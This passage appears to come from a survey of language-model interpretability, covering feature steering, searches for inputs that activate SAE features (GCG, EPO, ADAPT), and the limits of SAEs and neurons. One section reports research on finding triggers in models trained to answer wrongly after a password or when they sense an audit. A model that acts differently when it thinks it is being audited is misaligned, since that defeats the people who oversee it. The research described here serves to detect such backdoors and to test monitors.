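Stability equals 1 if the changes always lie along one line. If a feature raises only one token in one context and only a different token, by the same amount, in the next, stability is 0.71.

The other measure, collateral, is the number of later-layer features whose values change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits. Without this division, weak features would seem to have few side effects only because they have little effect overall.

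The change should be partly predictable. For a small change of strength α along direction d_i, the value of a later feature j changes by about α (∇f_j·d_i), so a direction that overlaps with many others should disturb more of them. Duan therefore measured how similar each feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours, which the paper calls crowding. Other statistics included the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits, how often it is active, and which features are active alongside it. In all four models, a regression on these statistics ranked features better than frequency or typical value alone.

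Duan tested whether the forecasts were useful in practice by predicting which features held out of the regression would be cleanest and which would be messiest, then steering with both groups in new contexts.

| Model | Best single predictor (rank correlation) | Stability, clean and messy group | Collateral, clean and messy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | crowding (0.47 with collateral) | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
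| Pythia-70M | direct effect on logits (0.39 with collateral) | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | size of the encoder weights (0.35 with stability) | 0.174 and 0.214* | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | direct effect on logits (0.46 with collateral) | 0.220 and 0.212* | 0.209 and 0.281 |

*The difference is not statistically significant.

The forecasts are informative, but no single rule works for every model. Crowding is the best warning sign only in GPT-2, which is also the only model where the chosen features were better on both measures. Among the larger models, the practical benefit is clearest in Llama, where the chosen features have about a quarter less collateral. But even the Llama features predicted to be clean have a stability of only 0.22, so their effects on the logits still differ greatly from one context to the next.

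Duan also added only one unit of each feature's direction, at a single token. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a strength of 200 at every token, in a later layer, to change the style of the same Gemma model. The formula that motivates the predictors holds only for small changes, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral was already weaker when Duan doubled the strength. For each new model and SAE, an operator would have to steer with a few hundred features to fit a forecast, then check the selected features again at the intended strength.

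## Constructing inputs that activate a chosen feature

The last use that Bricken and colleagues listed is to search for a text or image, called a constructed input, that activates a chosen feature or produces a chosen output. This changes only the network's input, whereas steering sets a feature's value inside the network. Researchers call the search feature visualisation when it produces images, and sometimes dreaming when it produces text.

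The two goals require different searches. To activate feature i, the search looks for the input t with the highest feature value f_i(t). To draw out a particular token, it can maximise

(logit of the chosen token) − (highest logit of any other token)

This difference is positive when the model ranks the chosen token first. Reaching one goal does not guarantee the other. For example, the early feature for "primary" that Arad and colleagues examined responds to the word but does not make the model write it, so an input that activates the feature may have no recognisable effect on the output.

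Three other kinds of input resemble constructed ones:

| Input | Where it comes from | What decides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed input | a search that alters an input step by step | the value of a feature or the logit of an output |
| Top dataset example | a scan of existing texts or images | the highest value of the feature in that collection |
| Ordinary prompt | a person or a language model that cannot see the activations | the meaning of the text |
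| Adversarial example | usually a search, often by small changes to a normal input | a wrong or forbidden output |

The line between constructed inputs and adversarial examples is not sharp, because the same search methods can produce both. For interpreting features, the difference between constructed inputs and dataset examples matters more. If every text about magnets in a dataset is in English, the examples that most activate a feature cannot show whether it responds to magnets in other languages, but a search can include text about magnets in Spanish.

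### Images made by gradient ascent

Researchers developed the method on image networks. An image is a list of numbers, so a search can change every pixel slightly and still have an image. If p is the list of pixel values, each step is

p ← p + η ∇f_i(p)

where ∇f_i(p) is the slope of the feature value with respect to each pixel, and η is a small step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise and repeated such steps for neurons and other directions in Inception v1, the network with a neuron for cat faces and car fronts.

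Gradient ascent alone did not work, because it filled the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activated the neuron strongly but do not occur in photographs. The changes to each pixel can be very small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If each number moves by 0.01 in the direction that increases the feature value, and the average slope is 0.01, the value rises by about 15, although a person would hardly see the difference. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand the patterns, but they think part of the cause is layers that skip pixels or merge neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

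The remedy is regularisation, which means adding constraints that keep the image natural. There are three main families:

- **Frequency penalties** discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They also suppress genuine edges.
- **Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
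- **Learned priors** use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. They give the most photographic images, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

With very strong regularisation, the search becomes much like picking pictures from a dataset, and the misleading correlations return.

A single constructed image can mislead even when it looks natural. For one neuron in Inception v1, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah and colleagues then constructed several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mainly responds to the texture of fur. Dataset examples, including a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, broadly confirmed this.

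### A baseball and a handwritten label

Knowing what a network has learned can also suggest an input without a search. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a map of the activations in Inception v1. The researchers ran a million training images through the network and recorded one activation vector from a random position in each. They arranged the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into cells, and averaged the vectors in each cell. They then drew an image for each average using feature visualisation, and used the gradient to estimate how much the average contributed to each class.

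The part of the atlas for "great white shark" showed water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something like a baseball. Carter (2019) took this as a hint that the network confuses the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's open mouth. When the researchers tested this by adding a patch from a picture of a baseball to a picture of a grey whale, the network's classification changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

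This is a good test because the atlas suggested a particular mistake, and the network then made it. However, it is only one chosen example, so it doesn't give a success rate. An atlas also contains only activations from the sampled images, so it can't show how the network responds to very different images.

A second case involves CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes CLIP neurons that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and writing. If a written name activates the same neuron as the object, a label stuck on a different object might change the classification. In one example, the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

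OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes the weakness to the abstraction that lets one neuron recognise a concept in many forms. Symbols can exploit it as well as words. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a finance neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

Such mistakes are partly due to the labels that people give CLIP to choose from, and wording those labels more carefully makes the mistakes considerably rarer. In both cases, the researchers used neurons or averages of activation vectors because SAEs were not yet used for this purpose.

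### Why text is harder

Text can't be adjusted gradually the way an image's pixels can, because a token can only be swapped for another token. A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and a search could adjust that vector gradually. But the adjusted vector usually doesn't match any token, and replacing it with the nearest token's embedding can remove most of the activation. Trying every text is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ texts of 12 tokens.

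The gradient can still help to choose single replacements. Let E_a be the embedding of the current token, E_b that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated gain from the swap is

(E_b − E_a)·g

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for all of the roughly 600,000 possible swaps in a 12-token text. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and a swap is a large change. The search therefore runs the model on a sample of promising swaps to measure their real effects. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on adversarial prompts, works this way. When GCG searches only for high activation, it tends to produce gibberish, the text equivalent of the noise in images.

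### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for unnatural text. For a prompt t, their evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) maximises

f(t) − λ C(t)

Here f(t) is the activation, and C(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which is lower when a language model finds each token more predictable from the ones before it. In ordinary 12-token passages it averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treated values below 6 as reasonably natural. The number λ sets the price of unnatural text. Since the best price differs between features and nobody knows it beforehand, EPO uses several at once:

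1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. Each belongs to one value of λ, and the eight values range from 0.1 to 10.
2. For every position in each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt. Each variant replaces the token at one random position with a token from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants to measure their activation and cross-entropy.
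5. For each value of λ, keep the variant with the highest score.
6. Repeat this 300 times. After every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts except one, so that the search can leave a dead end.

The search produces a range of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the feature moderately to strange ones that activate it strongly. Three prompts for one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, show how the weight given to fluency affects which prompt is chosen. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples.

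| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 | 9.36 | 2.45 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 | 6.33 | 2.90 |

The "Longlowball" prompt is best when λ, the weight on the penalty for unnatural text, is below about 0.66, and the prompt about frequency is best above that. The prompt about prices is never best, because the prompt about frequency is more fluent and activates the feature more strongly.

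The searches also found less obvious triggers for the neuron, including the Spanish word "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie for example", which hardly anyone writes. Thompson and colleagues compared the constructed prompts with the 64 examples that activated the neuron most strongly in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. At a cross-entropy of 4, the constructed prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples.

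But a single run is unreliable. Over 60 runs from different random starts, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron also responds to many unrelated texts at activations below 5, which a search for the maximum will not show. For another neuron, in an early layer, the search found higher activations than those in the dataset, but the researchers could not easily interpret any pattern in the prompts.

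They also tested random directions in activation space, 50 in each of seven layers, and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. EPO reached the highest activations when cross-entropy was not limited, but the scan did slightly better when they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. For these directions, EPO's advantage came from text unlike anything in the dataset.

### ContextBench

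*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on SAE features, which Thompson and colleagues did not try. The benchmark has 715 tasks: 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, 500 tasks in which a method must rewrite one sentence of a story, and ten models with a hidden trigger. The researchers chose features that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

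They also developed two extensions of EPO to help when changing one token at a time leaves the search stuck. This can happen, for example, when a better word consists of two tokens and changing only one of them makes the text worse.

- **EPO-Assist** shows the current prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds the new versions that it writes.
- **EPO-Inpainting** periodically keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a random selection of others. A second language model, which can fill gaps in the middle of a text, rewrites the rest.

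The baselines were GCG, the top dataset examples, and GPT-4o on its own. GPT-4o received the feature's Neuronpedia description and top examples, and had to write a text that activates the feature. The table covers the 102 features from Gemma 2 and includes only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The right-hand column shows each activation as a fraction of the feature's highest activation in the dataset examples.

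| Method | Features on which it beat the top dataset examples | Features on which it beat GPT-4o | Average relative activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% | 3.79 |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% | 3.56 |
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% | 3.11 |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% | 2.11 |
| Top dataset examples | – | 81.3% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% | – | 0.45 |

Access to the model's activations clearly helped. The extensions improved on EPO by less. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than EPO on 60% of the features and a lower one on 37%. The win rates are more trustworthy than the averages, because one dataset example scored 35 in the right-hand column, where by definition none should score above 1. The activations or the maximum must therefore sometimes have been wrong.

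The limits on cross-entropy also affect the comparison. In a human evaluation, fluency ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. But an upper limit of 9 would admit garbled text such as "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,", one of the strongest prompts for the "example" neuron, which had a cross-entropy of 8.16 in Pythia. The lower limit is meant to exclude repetition, but it might also exclude predictable, well-written text. GPT-4o had valid texts for only 75 features. Without the limits, its average rises to 0.68, which is still below the average for dataset examples, so the limits do not explain its poor result.

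GPT-4o did best on the stories. In one story, a hiker reaches the summit, and the method has to rewrite an earlier sentence so that the model predicts "injured" instead of "triumphant". GPT-4o changed the prediction more than EPO did in 87.5% of the stories. Its prompt included the target word, and a capable writer can make the hiker's injury more likely without using gradients. EPO-Assist used GPT-4o without giving it the target word, but still beat plain EPO in 68.8% of the stories.

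EPO sometimes reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target word was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO produced a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever", which made the model predict "rash" as the skin condition. EPO inserted the target word itself in eight of 20 sampled stories. A filter could reject such sentences, but someone has to anticipate each shortcut.

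### ADAPT

The penalty for unnatural text may not be worth using when the goal is only to understand a feature. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) examined this in *ADAPT*, using 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They compared four methods by raw activation, ignoring fluency: GCG, EPO, their own ADAPT, and BEAST, which extends a text one likely token at a time and keeps the best versions.

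ADAPT combines the other approaches. It first builds texts from likely tokens, as BEAST does, but can also insert tokens in the middle. It then alternates between swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps chosen for their probability under the language model. Throughout, it keeps separate groups of prompts so that one early success does not replace all the alternatives. The penalty for unnatural text becomes strong only in later rounds.

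ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST on 84.0%. GCG did relatively well in early layers and BEAST in the last ones, which explains why a combination does well.

Cardoso and colleagues also found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the features, whereas Graham and colleagues had found EPO ahead on 92.4%. The results are compatible because Graham and colleagues counted only text within their fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues removed that restriction and gave GCG six independent attempts per feature, while EPO, with the same effort, often produced versions of a single prompt that differed in fluency.

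Further tests showed why these searches so often fail. Among the 1,024 swaps that the gradient ranked highest, those near the top were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements tended to come from near the top. Luck also mattered, as repeated GCG runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the dataset maximum.

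Three raters scored how interpretable the prompts for 60 features were, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). GCG prompts with higher activation were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645, and those whose activation exceeded the dataset maximum nearly always showed the pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations but did not significantly improve the ratings. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than either version of GCG. One rater belonged to the research team, which also wrote the explanations the raters used, so a test by outsiders would be stronger.

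Fluency therefore seems unnecessary for recognising a feature's pattern, at least in a small model. It still matters for finding out which texts might activate a feature in ordinary use.

### Impostors

An input can strongly activate a feature without containing the concept that the feature normally represents. In the toy example, d_3 = (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with both d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1). Suppose one text contains only concept 3, with a value of 5, and another contains concepts 1 and 2, each with a value of 5, but not concept 3. If activation is measured as the dot product with d_3, it is 5 for the first text and 7 for the second.

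| True feature values | Activation vector | Projection on d_3 | Feature 3 in the decomposition with the lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 0 | (5, 5) | 7 | 6.25 |

A search that maximises the projection on d_3 selects an impostor, the text without concept 3, whenever no available text gives concept 3 a value above 7.

Searching on the feature value instead of the projection does not solve this, because dictionary learning methods penalize high totals. For the vector (5, 5), the values 1.25, 0 and 6.25 add up to 7.5, while the true values add up to 10, so the method reports feature 3 at 6.25, which is again higher than for the genuine text. Penalizing high totals is reasonable on ordinary data, where few overlapping concepts occur together, but a search for extreme activations can select texts that break this pattern.

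The activation atlas used an objective that puts more weight on the angle between the activation vector h and the target direction v:

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the projection times the n-th power of the cosine, and it hardly helps in the toy example. The cosine between (5, 5) and d_3 is 0.99, so the impostor scores 6.93 at n = 1 and scores higher than the genuine text until n reaches 34.

A fluency penalty does not reliably exclude impostors either, because a natural sentence can mention concepts 1 and 2 together. But impostors were probably uncommon among the strongest prompts in the study by Cardoso and colleagues, because raters found the expected pattern in nearly all the prompts whose activations exceeded the dataset maximum. Cardoso and colleagues expect interference between overlapping directions to matter mostly at lower activations, so an impostor is most likely when a search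 ends well below the values that the feature reaches on ordinary text.

Other evidence suggests caution even when a constructed prompt has the intended effect. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find garbled prompts that a model would continue in much the same way as ordinary ones. The garbled version of a request to construct a web address for a book recommendation site contains "books" and "gateway URL" among fragments of other words. The researchers did this for 17 open models with up to three billion parameters and for a small model they trained on children's stories.

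They then trained probes on a small number of neurons at the last token. The probes distinguished garbled prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy, although the outputs were similar. The probes performed near chance at separating two sets of ordinary prompts and, surprisingly, at separating ordinary prompts from randomly generated ones, so it is unclear exactly what they detect. In the chat models, the activations for each pair of prompts were similar in early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again shortly before the output.

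The garbled prompts also relied on tokens that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest the model may have learned these tokens poorly, which could make them unusually effective in a search.

The study shows that a constructed prompt can produce an ordinary result from unusual activations. Researchers who use such a prompt to study a feature should not assume that the rest of the network is behaving normally. The study does not measure how common impostors are, because its prompts were built to reproduce an output rather than to activate a feature.

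### Testing a feature's label

Constructed inputs can correct a feature label that people or language models wrote from dataset examples. Graham and colleagues describe a feature that seemed, from its top dataset examples, to respond to recent celebrities, but EPO and its extensions activated it more strongly with text mentioning famous people from the past. Another feature responds mostly to the number "1" but had a misleading Neuronpedia description. GPT-4o relied on that description and wrote texts that failed to activate the feature, while EPO and its extensions found texts that activated it.

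Because of impostors, such a result is only a hypothesis and needs testing. A researcher can write ordinary sentences that contain the supposed trigger, remove or replace it, and compare the feature values. In the toy example, testing texts that contain only concept 1 or only concept 2 would show that both concepts contributed to the strongest input's activation. Constructing several inputs from different starting points also helps, as it did with the neuron for dog fur.

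Searching for inputs that strongly activate a feature is better at finding unexpected triggers than at finding relevant inputs the feature misses. It would not have revealed that the "living room" feature tested by Kantamneni and colleagues is inactive on French text. Finding that gap would require a search that lowers the feature's activation while keeping living rooms in the text, with a way to check for them that doesn't rely on the feature.

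Running time limits the method to a modest number of features. One ADAPT search takes about 80 seconds on a single GPU, so searching for every feature would take about 15 days for an SAE with 16,384 features and about two and a half years for one with a million. A scan of a dataset can record the top examples for thousands of features at once. Searches are more practical for a few features that already matter, such as those in a monitor.

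Cardoso and colleagues also searched for texts that activate two features together. For one feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, ADAPT produced a garbled text containing "Stark magnet" (Stark is Iron Man's surname). The search failed for some pairs, for instance when each feature responds to a different single token and both must be active at the same position.

### Finding triggers and building tests

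Safety researchers would like to find rare inputs that make a model misbehave before users encounter them. Graham and colleagues tested a search for such inputs on models trained to behave differently when a trigger is present. Some gave wrong answers to science questions after a password, and another did so when the text suggested that someone was auditing the model. They gave the search the unwanted output but not the trigger.

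EPO performed poorly. It found one-token passwords in 5.1% of attempts and never found two- or three-token passwords. It also failed to recover the kind of text that suggests an audit. For a model that responded to news headlines from after a certain date, EPO sometimes found relevant subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, but its headlines scored only 1.1 out of 10 on average.

A password of two tokens resembles the conjunction y = f_1 × f_2. The slope with respect to f_1 is f_2, and the slope with respect to f_2 is f_1, so both slopes are zero when f_1 and f_2 are zero. The gradient then doesn't show that adding either token would bring the search closer to the password. Changing one token at a time doesn't help either, because a prompt with half the password has the same effect as one with none of it.

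Optimising inputs for an internal target worked much better than optimising them for the output. Graham and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the audit trigger, then used EPO to find inputs that activated the probe's direction. Nearly all of these inputs made the model give wrong answers, and they were much closer to the real trigger. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which is what an investigator would be trying to find. An SAE feature could supply a target without such examples if the decomposition contains a suitable feature and someone recognises it.

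Constructed inputs can also serve as test cases when the behaviour is already known. Developers of a monitor could search for fluent, harmless texts that push a feature above the alarm threshold, and use them to estimate which subjects will cause false alarms. They could also check whether a change in the model's answer persists when a person rewrites the constructed text in plain language. These tests cover only the inputs that the search finds. Because results vary so much between runs, a failed search is weak evidence that no such input exists.

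## Whether current decompositions are good enough

The case for all six uses is a short argument:

1. A decomposition that meets the three conditions allows the uses.
2. Current decompositions meet the three conditions.
3. So the uses are available.

The conditions concern when a feature is active, how it affects later layers, and how much of the layer the features cover. If current decompositions fail any of these conditions, the argument fails. But each use depends mainly on one condition, so some uses may still work, depending on which condition fails.

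### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger SAE divides a broad feature into narrower ones, such as the eleven that replaced the San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. An operator who watches only one of the eleven misses text that activates only the other ten. Watching all eleven solves the problem if the operator can find them.

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature survives but has exceptions. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction w, both of length one. On the token "short" both are present, so x = s + w. An SAE can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways:

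| Feature directions | "Starts with S" on "short" | "Short" on "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s and (s + w)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training penalises the total, so it favours the version in the bottom row. In that version, the "short" feature has absorbed the information about the initial letter, and the "starts with S" feature does not fire on a word that starts with S. It still fires on "snow" and "seven", so someone reading its top examples will not suspect that it misses other words. Training also favours the absorbed version in SAEs that limit the number of active features, because it needs one active feature instead of two.

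*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting and absorption among the main drawbacks of learned features. Absorption may explain why the Arabic-script feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature did.

Absorption harms monitoring the most. Suppose other features have absorbed 20% of the words that start with S, and the "starts with S" feature is active on all the rest and on nothing else. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which looks good, but the monitor misses a fifth of its targets at any threshold because the feature's value on them is exactly zero. A probe that computes x·s gives 1 on "short" and on every other S word, so absorption may be one reason probes on raw activations did better in the detection tests.

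The same problem affects steering. Ablating the "starts with S" feature on the token "short" changes nothing, because the feature is already off there. Raising the "short" feature elsewhere also adds some of the "starts with S" direction, which pushes the model towards other S words.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Even a correct account of when a feature is active may reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights, some drawn to have the same average and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they used a trained model but gave it a new random vector each time a token occurred, even when the token was repeated.

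They then took 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one from examples. To score a description, they showed a language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it which marks matched the feature's real activity. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs' reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks. The scores differed more in the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one this way.

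A random network can produce describable features because it treats the same token consistently. The input is also already sparse, since any one word is absent from most positions in a text. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a single word, and the description of that feature will be right. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it, but do not determine which.

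They did find one difference, in how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens. They measured this with the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on a given token. Entropy is 0 if the feature is active on only one token and 3 if its activity is spread evenly over eight. It increased in later layers of trained models, as it should if features become more abstract, but stayed lower in random models. SAEs on trained models therefore seem to find something that training produced, but the usual scores do not measure it.

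This result mainly weakens attempts to show that training has taught a network some property of its data. Besides finding a well-described feature, researchers would have to look for it in a copy of the network with random weights and fail to find it there.

### Labels that do not describe the effect

AxBench and other steering tests have shown that a label can correctly describe when a feature is active but be wrong about how the feature affects the output. Such a label is good enough for a monitor, which only reads the feature, but it is a poor guide to steering. It can also mislead someone trying to show that a model relied on a property. A large contribution shows that the feature affected the output, but if the label does not fit that effect, the contribution does not show that the property named in the label mattered.

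The problem affects neurons as well as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" when a prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. Anyone who relied on those texts would conclude that the neuron has two unrelated meanings, and would not expect steering with it to produce a name.

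### What the reconstruction error costs

Researchers usually measure coverage relative to setting a layer to zero, which can damage the model so much that an SAE with a high percentage still makes predictions considerably worse. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 7.0 with a layer set to zero. An SAE that recovers 95% of the difference leaves the loss at 2.25, so the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 22% lower than normal, since e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78.

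That loss is for a single layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the replacement matched the original on only half of the prompts they tested. Smith and colleagues found information about harmful intent in the error, so the part that the decomposition misses is not just noise.

An incomplete list of features most weakens claims that something is absent. If researchers find no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception in the part of its activations that the SAE does not reconstruct. But a detector for a known feature can work well even if the SAE misses thousands of others.

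### Different SAEs, different features

Researchers also get different lists of features from the same model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions this among the disappointments that led the field to look for other methods. It can happen when an SAE has room for too few features. Suppose, for example, that a model represents four equally rare concepts that never occur together, each along its own perpendicular direction, and the SAE has room for three features. The best it can do is rebuild three concepts exactly and leave out the fourth. Which one it leaves out depends on its random initial weights, because nothing in the data determines it.

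Two such SAEs share only a quarter of their features. They are equally accurate, but an investigator using one might report a concept that an investigator using the other says is absent. Training several SAEs can reduce the chance of missing a concept. If each of two SAEs had an independent 1/4 chance of missing it, both would miss it with probability 1/16. But real omissions are not independent, because a concept that is rare in the training data will probably be missing from every SAE trained on that data, as reward-model bias was in the hidden-objective exercise.

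Even an SAE with no reconstruction error would not guarantee a complete explanation. The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a large enough catalogue of features fully describes a model only under the strong assumptions that the model's whole computation consists of such features and that people can understand what each one means. The essay argues that a model could be built from separate linear parts, many of which match no human concept.

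### Neurons as the unit

Reconstruction error and disagreement between SAEs arise because researchers train a second network to approximate the first. Neurons don't have these problems because they are parts of the model itself. Researchers had given up on neurons because many responded to unrelated things and explanations in terms of neurons seemed to need far more parts, as in Marks and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement.

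According to Arora and colleagues, such comparisons mistakenly treated the entries of an MLP's output as its neurons. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, and a matrix then mixes the results, so each entry of the output combines the activities of all the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activities before mixing, the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller.

They used the same subject-verb task, in which m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they kept its neurons as they were, set every other neuron to its average activity, and calculated

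faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_model is the result for the intact model, and m_none is the result with every neuron set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and the others intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 5 for the intact model, 1 with every neuron set to its average, 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the circuit set to its averages, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

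When the researchers chose neurons by integrated gradients, the circuits still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features. They closed this gap with RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input before computing the gradient. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. With it, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. On questions like the one about Dallas and Austin, the researchers also found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

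This is good evidence that neurons are as practical as SAE features for tracing a computation, and the researchers got similar results with two Gemma 2 models. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and a small circuit can still be hard to understand. MLP neurons also don't explain how attention moves information between tokens.

### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He had helped establish the view that neurons are hopelessly mixed, and he now argues that he and others misread the evidence. His main example is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes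 lower its activation.

He also retrained Inception v1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. He reports that nearly every neuron in the last layer then became easy to interpret, although the model's size and training data had not changed. When he made the model smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not start to combine unrelated ones. If superposition caused neurons to combine unrelated concepts, the smaller model should have had more neurons that did so.

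Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect more, related patterns during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. Another neuron fired on "pr", some Bengali text and strings of encoded characters, but the Bengali words and the decoded strings also involved "pr".

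His best-known figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activity in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. He estimates that

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related branches;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

These figures come from what he calls preliminary audits, and he warns against treating them as precise. They depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly the auditors define a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if the auditors count only strong activations, but it can have several if they include weak ones and define a job narrowly.

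The increase since 2023 also looks larger than it is. That year, Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blogger thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. It reports that Cammarata recently examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of them, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. Since the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

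### Objections to the 90% figure

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples look polysemantic to him. The objection is serious because a determined person can find a common theme in almost any set of texts. A theme is more convincing if it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs. The V-shape account does fairly well by this standard, since Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. But these examples were selected, so they don't show how often the account predicts correctly.

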